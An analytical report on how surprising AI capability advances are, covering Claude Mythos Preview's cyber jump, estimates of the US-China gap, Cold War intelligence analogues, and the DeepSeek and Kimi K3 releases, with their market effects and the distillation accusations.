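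### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It limited access to a few major technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first (IAPS, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, 2026). Few observers were probably surprised that a leading model came from Anthropic, because in February its Claude Opus 4.6 had been only about one point, or roughly a month of progress, below the record on Epoch AI's index. If Mythos Preview was unexpected, that was almost entirely because it was more capable than observers expected the worldwide frontier to be.

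The best public evidence of a jump is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The review combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index and compared Mythos Preview with the straight line that models had followed since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two weeks later, was 2 to 3 months ahead. Sceptics who had found the two models about equal were relying on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated.

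Most of those benchmarks test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded serious vulnerabilities at 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

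The blogger thezvi disputes in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was a break in trend, given its greater size and the time that had passed, but argues that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively one. An observer who knew that Anthropic was training a much larger model could therefore have forecast the result, but the jump could still surprise most people outside the company, because few of them were in a position to know.

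At least one government body, AISI, was surprised by progress at the frontier, and anyone can check this against its dated forecasts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from less than threefold to almost sixfold. Newer models then exceeded the projections. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, and the institute later ranked the jumps of April 2026 among the largest it had seen since it began testing in 2023.

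AISI had access to the model, but most governments did not. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes governments around the world "clamoring" for Mythos and GPT-5.5 to learn what they would face once attackers had similar tools. Little else about their reactions is public. These governments seem to have wanted warning of a dangerous capability so they could protect themselves, and nothing suggests that they had misjudged who would build it.

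### The public frontier and the undisclosed one

Mythos Preview has no score on Epoch AI's general index because too few public benchmark results exist for it. hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, notes that Anthropic keeps its own edition of the index, built mostly on internal benchmarks, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. scaling01 converted Anthropic's figures and got about 161 points, with a margin of error from 158 to 166. scaling01 also reports that Anthropic's employees could use a version of the model from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

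On 24 February the best public models scored about 156 or 157 points. If the employees already had the finished model, which is uncertain, the true frontier was 4 or 5 points above the public one, or about four months ahead. Given the margin of error, the gap could have been anywhere from one to ten points. Outsiders could not have made even this rough estimate at the time.

The public frontier is the same for all observers, and they can check it because Epoch AI publishes its data and code. If the baseline included undisclosed models, the developer, its own government and foreign governments could each have a different figure for F, with no public way to check it. But under a duty based on the public frontier, a model counts as news only when it is published, which may be months after it began to matter. Published estimates of the gap between countries are limited in the same way. CAISI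 compares only publicly released models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates may understate the true gap because laboratories hold back some of their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

However, disclosing Mythos Preview's score would not at first have changed the gap in months. As scaling01 points out, a new model far above the laggard's present level does not change when the frontier passed that level. The jump appears immediately in the gap in points, or in a forecast of how long catching up will take. Extending the trend of Chinese models, scaling01 expected them to reach 161 points in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. A government that followed only the usual figure in months would have missed the size of the American advance.

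### Jumps in one domain and catch-ups

An overall index can also hide a jump in the domain that matters most. In the week of the announcement, Epoch AI's trend line for the general index was at 159.6, with a 90% band from 156.7 to 164.2. Mythos Preview scored 161, well within that band, so on the general index it was an ordinary new record, but on the cyber index it was 7 months early. An overall index can also hide a weakness in one domain. Kimi K3 did well on general indices, but UK AISI / CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far below the leaders in cyber.

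The obvious remedy is a separate baseline for each dangerous domain, but the cyber index shows the drawbacks. Domain indices rely on fewer tests, which saturate quickly, and Epoch AI knew of no public test for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough. Suppose a treaty had required notice of any model more than six months ahead of the cyber trend. Epoch AI's central estimate of 7 months would have met the threshold, but its interval of 3 to 13 months extends well below six. The estimate also appeared nine weeks after the announcement. A developer could have used its own test results to decide sooner whether notice was required, but the other side could not have checked a baseline that relied on those results.

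More tests would not help detect a catch-up, because F does not change when a model below it improves, however much it improves, unless it passes F. No Chinese model has yet set a record on Epoch AI's index, so a duty to report unexpected rises in that record would so far have applied only to the United States.

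## What a state expects of its rivals

Rival surprise depends on the expected gap, E[G], which no published index tracks. Officials in the same government disagree about it, some have reasons to misstate it, and governments keep their most careful estimates secret.

### Five places to look for a state's expectation

The phrase "the United States expected" is shorthand, because a government consists of many people with different information and different jobs. At least five things could serve as proxies for a state's expectations of a rival: its intelligence agencies' secret estimates, its technical offices' published evaluations, its ministers' statements, the assumptions behind its policies, and the beliefs of its investors and citizens.

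A state's secret intelligence estimate has the best claim to be its expectation of a rival, since analysts write it for the people who decide. But foreign governments cannot see it, and what the agencies publish is much vaguer. In their March 2026 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The phrase ranks China second without giving the size of the gap, so only a Chinese model that advanced the worldwide frontier could contradict it. In an earlier assessment, covered in BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*, the agencies judged that Beijing wants to displace the US as the top AI power by 2030. China could have that ambition however far behind it was.

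CAISI's evaluations are easier to use because they include a number and a method. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, lists among its tasks assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition. In May 2026 CAISI generalized from the one DeepSeek model it had tested and estimated that the US usually leads by roughly eight months. This is probably the closest thing to an official public forecast of the gap. Ministers need not believe this estimate, however, and Chinese readers may doubt CAISI's neutrality because NIST also describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI.

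A state's policies are also evidence of what it expects. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China on the assumption that a shortage will slow Chinese developers. The restrictions show that officials think China's lag is worth keeping, but not how long they think it is. Policy signals can also conflict. On 14 May 2026, Reuters reported that the US had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Bessent stressed the need to keep the American lead in a CNBC (2026) interview the same day, but when asked about the clearances, he said that he had not heard of them and that they were a matter for the Commerce Department. A Chinese analyst trying to infer the American forecast from chip policy would have had to decide whether Bessent's statements or the Commerce Department's clearances better reflected it.

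Markets and the public can hold expectations that the available evidence does not support, so that evidence is a poor guide to what they expected. Angelo Calvello, an investment consultant, argued in Institutional Investor (2025) that DeepSeek's January 2025 release should not have surprised anyone, because the company had already published more than ten research papers. The release still surprised American investors and technology executives.

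### What American officials said in 2026

On 14 April, Bessent said that American AI was three to six months ahead and dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up rapidly, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. CAISI published its estimate of an eight-month gap on 1 May. By 14 May, Bessent was telling CNBC that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", though he said their industry was very advanced. At a White House briefing later that month, he again said China was second and "trailing substantially", according to *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*, from the Indian news agency IANS.

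Bessent may not have changed his mind between April and May. In April he argued that Mythos had multiplied capabilities so much that a follower would find it very difficult to catch up, which is compatible with a short backward-looking gap. "Substantially" could describe a lead of three months or two years, so a Chinese release could not easily disprove a claim worded that way. President Trump used the same word on 27 July, according to IANS's *US ahead of China in AI* (2026).

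Former officials have been more precise. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported in June that David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months in October (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, put it at seven months in early December and added that he usually heard that figure (IANS, *Pottinger*, 2026). Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 was also seven months. If Pottinger was passing on a published figure, his statement adds no evidence for it, and the same may be true of other round numbers in this debate.

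Suppose a Chinese company now releases a model that everybody agrees is five months behind the frontier. That gap falls inside Treasury Secretary Bessent's April range, so he has no reason for surprise. It is one month shorter than the low end of Sacks's range and three months shorter than the eight months estimated by CAISI, the government's own testing centre. Bessent and CAISI would disagree about whether anything unexpected had happened, though both would be accurately reporting what they had said. How surprised CAISI should be is harder to work out, because its figure describes the usual lead and gives no probability for a lead of five months.

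Statements of this kind are weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders expect. DeepSeek was presenting its own product when it reported favourable test results for V4 Pro, and China Daily, a state newspaper, used an American-owned research firm's figure when it called October's 3% gap the lowest on record. Neither is a government estimate. Among third countries, Britain has AISI's published estimates for cyber. Pottinger said that India, Japan and Germany were "nowhere near" the American frontier, but this is an American opinion of those countries and does not show what their governments expect of China or the US.

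### Reasons to stretch or shrink a lead

Many of these speakers were also advocating a position. Bessent attributed the AI talks with China to the American lead, and defending the talks on those grounds requires the lead to look secure. Sacks was warning that America could lose its lead through overregulation, an argument that is most persuasive if the lead is substantial but still at risk.

*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic, by contrast, saw Chinese rivals rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation and wanted tighter export controls. Such controls would hold back Anthropic's competitors whether or not they helped national security. Pottinger also thought the gap was fairly small. He blamed this on Nvidia's chips and called the controversy over them the largest national security scandal in his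 memory. Sullivan gave nearly the same number as Pottinger but cautioned against pursuing the lead at the expense of safety.

None of this shows that anybody lied. The motives would bias the figures in different directions, yet most of the figures still fall between three and nine months. But a foreign government reading one speech cannot tell how much of the number is forecast and how much is advocacy. Secret estimates avoid some of that problem because they are not written for voters or rivals. The early Cold War can help show whether they are also more accurate, because the US has since declassified many of its estimates from that time.

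### The Soviet bomb, 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. The test did not advance the worldwide frontier, so the Americans' surprise came from misjudging how far behind the Soviet Union was.

In this case "the United States expected" is close to literally true. In July 1948 the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman a one-page forecast, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). It gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence agencies of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force agreed with the estimate. The armed services and the responsible committee of Congress also received it.

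*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), by a CIA historian, traces the forecast through its successive versions, drawing mainly on the work of the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates. A State Department note gives the date predicted in the July 1949 version, which came from a joint committee of the agencies.

| Date of estimate | Body | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Between 1950 and 1953 |
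| June 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA, with other US agencies | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| July 1949 | Joint committee of US agencies | Mid-1950 at the earliest |
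| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The last of these estimates appeared five days before the test. The Americans had expected a gap of about eight years, but it was four. Steury remarks that further analysis had made the forecasts more precise but less accurate. The closest forecast was the June 1947 limit, which was only four months too late, but the analysts abandoned it within the year.

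The size of the forecast's error depends on which of its dates is used. The bomb came nearly four years before the most probable date and ten months before the earliest possible date. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR*, written after the test, compared the explosion with the earliest possible date, which gave the smaller error. Even that date was meant to err on the early side. The State Department note explains that military planners used the estimates and therefore wanted them to assume that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly.

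### How the estimate went wrong

Secrecy was the first obstacle. The Soviet interior ministry ran the nuclear sites, deep inside the country, and by March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. But secrecy was only part of the problem. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, two RAND Corporation researchers, Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish, later showed that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as the American effort. They relied mostly on Soviet scientific journals that had sat almost untouched in the Library of Congress.

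With so little information, the analysts used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, a stage the US had reached in December 1942, 31 months before its first bomb test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts called the absolute lower limit. They considered this the worst case because it assumed the Soviets would move as fast as the Americans.

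A follower can move faster than the leader did. The Soviets had the official American history of the bomb project, published in 1945, material from spies, and help from captured and recruited German scientists. Above all, they knew that a bomb could work. Steury notes that the office did not believe espionage had helped the Soviets, and that the CIA held this view until at least 1950. AI developers who are catching up have similar advantages. They can read published methods or distil a leader's model, and they know from the leader's results that a given level of capability is attainable. The time the leader took is therefore a weak guide to the time they will need.

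The most damaging mistake was to treat uranium ore, an input that looked measurable, as if it were the capability. The US had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, with a uranium content of 50% or more, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%. An Anglo-American trust took control of foreign supplies, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. Analysts concluded that these measures were working and that a lack of ore would hold the Soviets back, whatever they had learned from Germans or spies. The British forecast rested mainly on the same reasoning.

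Early evidence against this view came in January 1947, when an informant reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. Total American calcium production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody had another use for so much of it. The shipments implied that the Soviets might be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than their known reserves could support. The analysts trusted the estimate of reserves, which came from prewar geological surveys, over the evidence from the shipments. They reasoned that the Soviets could not have enough ore for a programme of that size, so the programme must be going badly. In fact the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence had no direct evidence of.

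By July 1948 the CIA had accepted that its figures for Soviet uranium were too low. It raised its forecast of the number of bombs the Soviets could build by 1955, but left the most probable date of the first bomb at mid-1953.

Steury also suggests another cause, that the office was busy with other things. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb alone. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, likewise found that the subject had become marginal for analysts preoccupied with Soviet intentions.

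Chips now play much the same role in estimates of Chinese AI as uranium did in estimates of the Soviet bomb. Analysts can roughly count them and governments can restrict them, but a forecast based on chips must also predict how much capability developers will get from each one, which changes quickly. Calvello lists exaggerated faith in export controls among the reasons DeepSeek surprised Americans, though Pottinger may still be right that Nvidia's chips explain much of China's progress. The comparison with uranium is limited because anyone can download and test most leading Chinese models, whereas Western analysts had no Soviet bomb to examine before the test. Errors about the gap therefore rarely last long after the next release, unless a developer is keeping its best model to itself.

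Even after being wrong once, the US was shocked again by the timing of the first Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The test came only nine months after the first American one.

The 1949 test surprised the US government by showing what the Soviets could build, but Moscow had also underestimated what the Americans could detect. It had not announced the test, and the Americans detected it themselves. When Truman made the finding public on 23 September, the news evidently shocked the Soviets, who had no idea that the US could identify a distant nuclear explosion, History News Network reports.

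### Sputnik, 1957

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. American intelligence had predicted the date roughly right, but most Americans were still astonished. *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article by Ryan and Keeley in the CIA's own journal, describes the warnings. In a National Intelligence Estimate of December 1955, US intelligence concluded that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. The next month, the CIA's scientific office moved the date up to late 1956 or early 1957 if the Soviets made an all-out effort. In the estimate of March 1957, US intelligence judged that the Soviets could launch a satellite that year and would probably make a major effort to be first.

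The CIA has an interest in showing that it was right, and its 2017 statement *Sputnik* holds that the launch stunned the public and press but not the policy and intelligence communities. But the estimates date from before the launch. John and Stein's account, in which Americans had assumed that their own satellite would be first, fits the public better than the White House. President Eisenhower had chosen a satellite project, Vanguard, that would not be ready before 1958, and he had rejected a faster Army proposal. An official who knew of both that schedule and the March estimate had good reason to expect the Soviets to launch first.

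Even the officials had not expected a launch in October. Ryan and Keeley distinguish between strategic warning, that an event is likely within some period or that a rival is capable of it, and tactical warning, which gives a date. The CIA had plenty of strategic warning but little tactical warning. By the CIA's account, its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent, yet on 5 July the agency's director, Allen Dulles, wrote that the evidence did not support estimating the probability of when it would happen. A report of 30 September gave the impression that the launch was not close. In a review the following year, the CIA admitted that it had estimated when the Soviets could orbit a satellite but had not predicted that they would. A forecast about AI would be ambiguous in the same way. An agency that believes a Chinese laboratory could match today's best American model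 by spring has not necessarily predicted that the laboratory will try, or that it will publish the result.

Knowledge was also uneven inside the government. Dulles told the National Security Council after the launch that it had not been a surprise, but the CIA had briefed only a few senior members of Congress on Soviet satellites. William Minshall, an Ohio congressman who was almost certainly not one of them, accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch".

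Eisenhower said on 9 October that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", and neither the press nor the public believed him. Senator Stuart Symington called for a special session of Congress, a "missile czar" and an end to the ceiling on defence spending. The pressure on American policy therefore came largely from people who had not seen the estimates. Knowing that the president was calm would have done little to help a rival predict the American reaction.

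Eisenhower could have shown the public some of his reasons. He worried more about long-range missiles than satellites, and he had learned from secret U-2 spy plane flights that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. In November, Dulles advised him to disclose that the US could photograph Soviet missile sites. Eisenhower kept the flights secret, so Americans had no way to check what their government had expected.

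## The surprises of DeepSeek in 2025 and Kimi K3 in 2026

Two Chinese AI releases, eighteen months apart, alarmed many Americans. Most of the evidence about Chinese AI is public, whereas Eisenhower kept his reasons for calm secret. Testers have since measured the models, and several observers said what they had expected, so readers can work out roughly who was wrong and about what.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

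DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. To make R1, DeepSeek trained V3 further to work through problems step by step, as OpenAI's o1-preview had done since September 2024. Anyone could download R1, and it showed users its reasoning, which o1 did not. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) describes R1 as broadly level with o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 per million for o1-preview's.

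The cost of making the models caused more dispute. DeepSeek put V3's training at $5.576 million, and a later peer-reviewed account put the reinforcement-learning stage of R1 at about $294,000. Stanford's AI Index estimates $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. But Bank of America called DeepSeek's $5.576 million "misleading" because it excludes earlier research and trial runs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The figures for DeepSeek's models also come mostly from DeepSeek itself, and Taboga notes that later analysts doubted them.

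Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts thought the US was at least three years ahead of China when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Chow names DeepSeek's R1 as the most notable of the releases that cut that lead to months. Investors separately expected that a model near the frontier would need an enormous number of chips.

Investors took a while to notice the challenge from DeepSeek. Share prices hardly moved until a week after R1's release, when outside analyses and figures on its popularity had circulated. NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek had by then reached the top of Apple's App Store. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%. V3's training cost, which did much to alarm investors, had been public for a month.

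They reasoned that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, but this proved wrong, at least over the following year. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Lower prices led people to use models much more, and step-by-step reasoning increased the computing that each task required.

### Amodei's case that DeepSeek was on trend

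Two days after Nvidia's fall, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the best-known argument that little had happened. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had produced a model that performed almost as well as American models 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money, though not for as little as people were suggesting.

The argument starts from the fall in training costs, as better algorithms and hardware make a given level of capability cheaper to reach each year. In 2020, Amodei's team at OpenAI estimated that better algorithms alone cut the cost 1.68-fold a year, and by 2025 he guessed that the total was about fourfold. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. On that trend, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much by the time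 of V3. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, which Amodei counted as another factor of two. Together, the two factors give about eight, so V3 would have been on trend at an eighth of the cost of the American models.

Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, so V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts only if the American models cost more than that. Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If it cost $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, which is less than the eightfold difference the trend predicts. He concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best.

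This calculation depends heavily on how fast costs were falling and which American model is used for comparison. If costs had been falling only twofold a year, the expected ratio would have been about four, and V3 would have been cheaper than the trend predicted when compared with any American model that cost more than $22 million. An outsider who applied the original factor of eight to Stanford's $170 million figure for Llama 3.1-405B would have expected V3 to cost about $21 million, nearly four times what DeepSeek reported. Anthropic knew what Sonnet had cost and most other people did not, so Amodei's calm and the investors' alarm could both have been reasonable.

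Amodei also distinguished the cost of one training run from a company's total spending. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, which he guessed was a half to a third of what the main American companies had. R1 impressed him less than V3 because training by reinforcement learning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought large gains. As a result, for a short time, several companies that already had a strong ordinary model could make a good reasoning model.

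He did consider it new, and geopolitically significant, that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs. In this report's terms, he denied a frontier surprise but conceded part of a rival surprise.

Amodei had a stake in this conclusion because his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for stronger export controls on chips a few weeks earlier. If DeepSeek had matched American companies with hardly any chips, investors might have questioned Anthropic's spending and politicians might have questioned the controls. But some of his evidence is public. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost users about a tenth as much, so large price drops were already normal. He also called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", and Nvidia's later revenue supports that view.

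### Methods that were new

Others thought DeepSeek had done something original. Amodei himself credited it with real engineering advances, including in managing the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the text so far, and in "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network handles each token. V3 and R1 have 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) but use only 37 billion of them for each token.

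R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, is a stronger candidate for a new advance. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without human feedback, and it still began to reason step by step. The technology analyst Ben Thompson considered it more significant than R1, according to a summary of his views in SegmentFault's *DeepSeek 常见问题解答*. Amodei's essay argues that DeepSeek had done little that was new, but it does not mention R1-Zero, which is a significant omission. American laboratories may already have known that this kind of training worked, but outsiders could not tell whether they did.

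Even so, R1 was about as good as o1, so the new method in R1-Zero was no reason to raise estimates of the frontier. It did suggest that Chinese laboratories would produce more original work, and so that the gap would be smaller in future.

Thompson compared the reaction to an earlier shock. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei announced the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced 7-nanometre chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Thompson wrote in his newsletter, Stratechery, that month that the chip "shouldn't be a surprise". In his view, Washington overreacted because people there did not understand how chips are made, and the overreaction led to a wider ban on chip sales to China. The wider rules, issued in October 2023, covered the H800, one of the chips DeepSeek is reported to own.

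Huawei's chip is a clear example of a rival's advance that surprised some observers more than others. It did not advance the worldwide frontier in chips, and specialists could foresee it, but the less informed observers were the ones who changed policy. DeepSeek is only partly comparable. Thompson also wrote that DeepSeek had "completely upended people's expectations" about competition with China, although he denied that it was a Sputnik moment. Angelo Calvello pointed out that DeepSeek had already published its research, which suggests that specialists could have foreseen its advance, but there is much less evidence that they did.

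Official tests of R1 came only in September 2025, when CAISI compared it and two newer DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost all of them and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to use. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". The results cannot establish how good R1 was in January, because the American models included GPT-5, which came out in August. They do show that the price advantage that had shaken investors no longer held against every American model by September.

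### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, and its weights became public on 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

*Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come this close for another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional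 wisdom that China was six to eight months behind.

Seven weeks before K3, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) had already reported a shorter estimate from Epoch AI, which put the average lag of open-weight models at four months, or six by the stricter rule.

Axios quickly declared that America's commanding lead was gone, citing K3's first place in a test of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). The Associated Press, in Fortune (2026), reported that K3 had taken the US technology industry by surprise. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the coding result "concerning" and used it to argue for light regulation. An article in Transformer, which OODA Loop excerpts, argued instead that K3 was a good model but short of the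 frontier.

Benchmark results supported both sides. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world on its own index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. None of the 35 measured cyber, biology or chemistry, and 24 were vision or agent tests. The Decoder reported that K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90%. None of these comparisons included Anthropic's Mythos, which was not on general release (RANE, 2026).

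K3 was not cheap by DeepSeek's standards, and Taboga concludes that it was a near-frontier model at a near-frontier price. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 needed many tokens to reach an answer. Running the whole Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was also less than half as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol.

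### The fall in share prices

American share indices fell by almost the same amount as in January 2025, but different companies lost value. The table shows Taboga's figures for the two periods.

| Shares | DeepSeek, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
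| MiniMax (Chinese AI company) | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai (Chinese AI company) | not listed | −35.1% |

The July losses in chip shares are poor evidence of surprise about K3. The shares were already falling, companies were reporting earnings, and fighting between the US and Iran had flared up again. Taboga does not try to separate these causes. Such general news is less likely to explain the biggest losses. Zhipu had made the best open-weight model until K3 appeared, and its shares fell far more than those of large Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which develop AI but also earn money in other ways.

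Another Chinese company seems to have surprised Zhipu's shareholders. If so, they had misjudged the gap between two laboratories in the same country, which an estimate of China's overall lag could not have shown them. A government that follows only the best Chinese model could similarly misjudge which company will build the next one.

### The British and American cyber tests

On 23 July, a week after the announcement and before the weights were public, the British and American testing institutes published a joint assessment of K3's cyber abilities. They used a 41-task exploit benchmark and a 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

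| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the exploit benchmark | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks on which the model reached the most serious outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models had completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it access to the network. Its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the comparison shows what the models are able to do. The public versions of those American models are more restricted.

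The results are preliminary. K3's overall cyber score rests on one benchmark, and the simulated network had no defenders. But the differences are large and consistent. K3 was the strongest open-weight model yet on these tests, but it was far from the frontier.

This matters for both purposes of notice. A bank's security staff would want to know that anybody could soon download K3, a somewhat better hacking model than GLM-5.2, even though it was well behind Mythos. An American official worried about losing the lead had reason to be reassured by that gap. But by the time the assessment appeared, share prices had fallen and American officials had begun to accuse Moonshot of theft.

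### The distillation dispute

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models. Doing it with a competitor's model can break the competitor's terms of use, but people disagree about whether it is theft.

Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 21 July that the administration was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones and could impose sanctions, according to MeriTalk. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. He presented no evidence that Fable's output had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The White House also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief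 executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

The most direct Chinese denial came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who joked that if Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Several researchers also called the accusations political or reckless and pointed out that a model's output has no copyright. Taboga reports that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude data from earlier campaigns went into K3.

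Xian's timing argument is weaker than it sounds. Fable 5 first came out on 9 June, 37 days before K3, although US officials briefly interrupted some foreigners' access that month. Moonshot also did not need Fable to learn from Claude. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. K3 later did best at much the same things, which hints that it may have learned them from Claude. But customers also pay for these skills, so Moonshot would have had reason to concentrate on them anyway.

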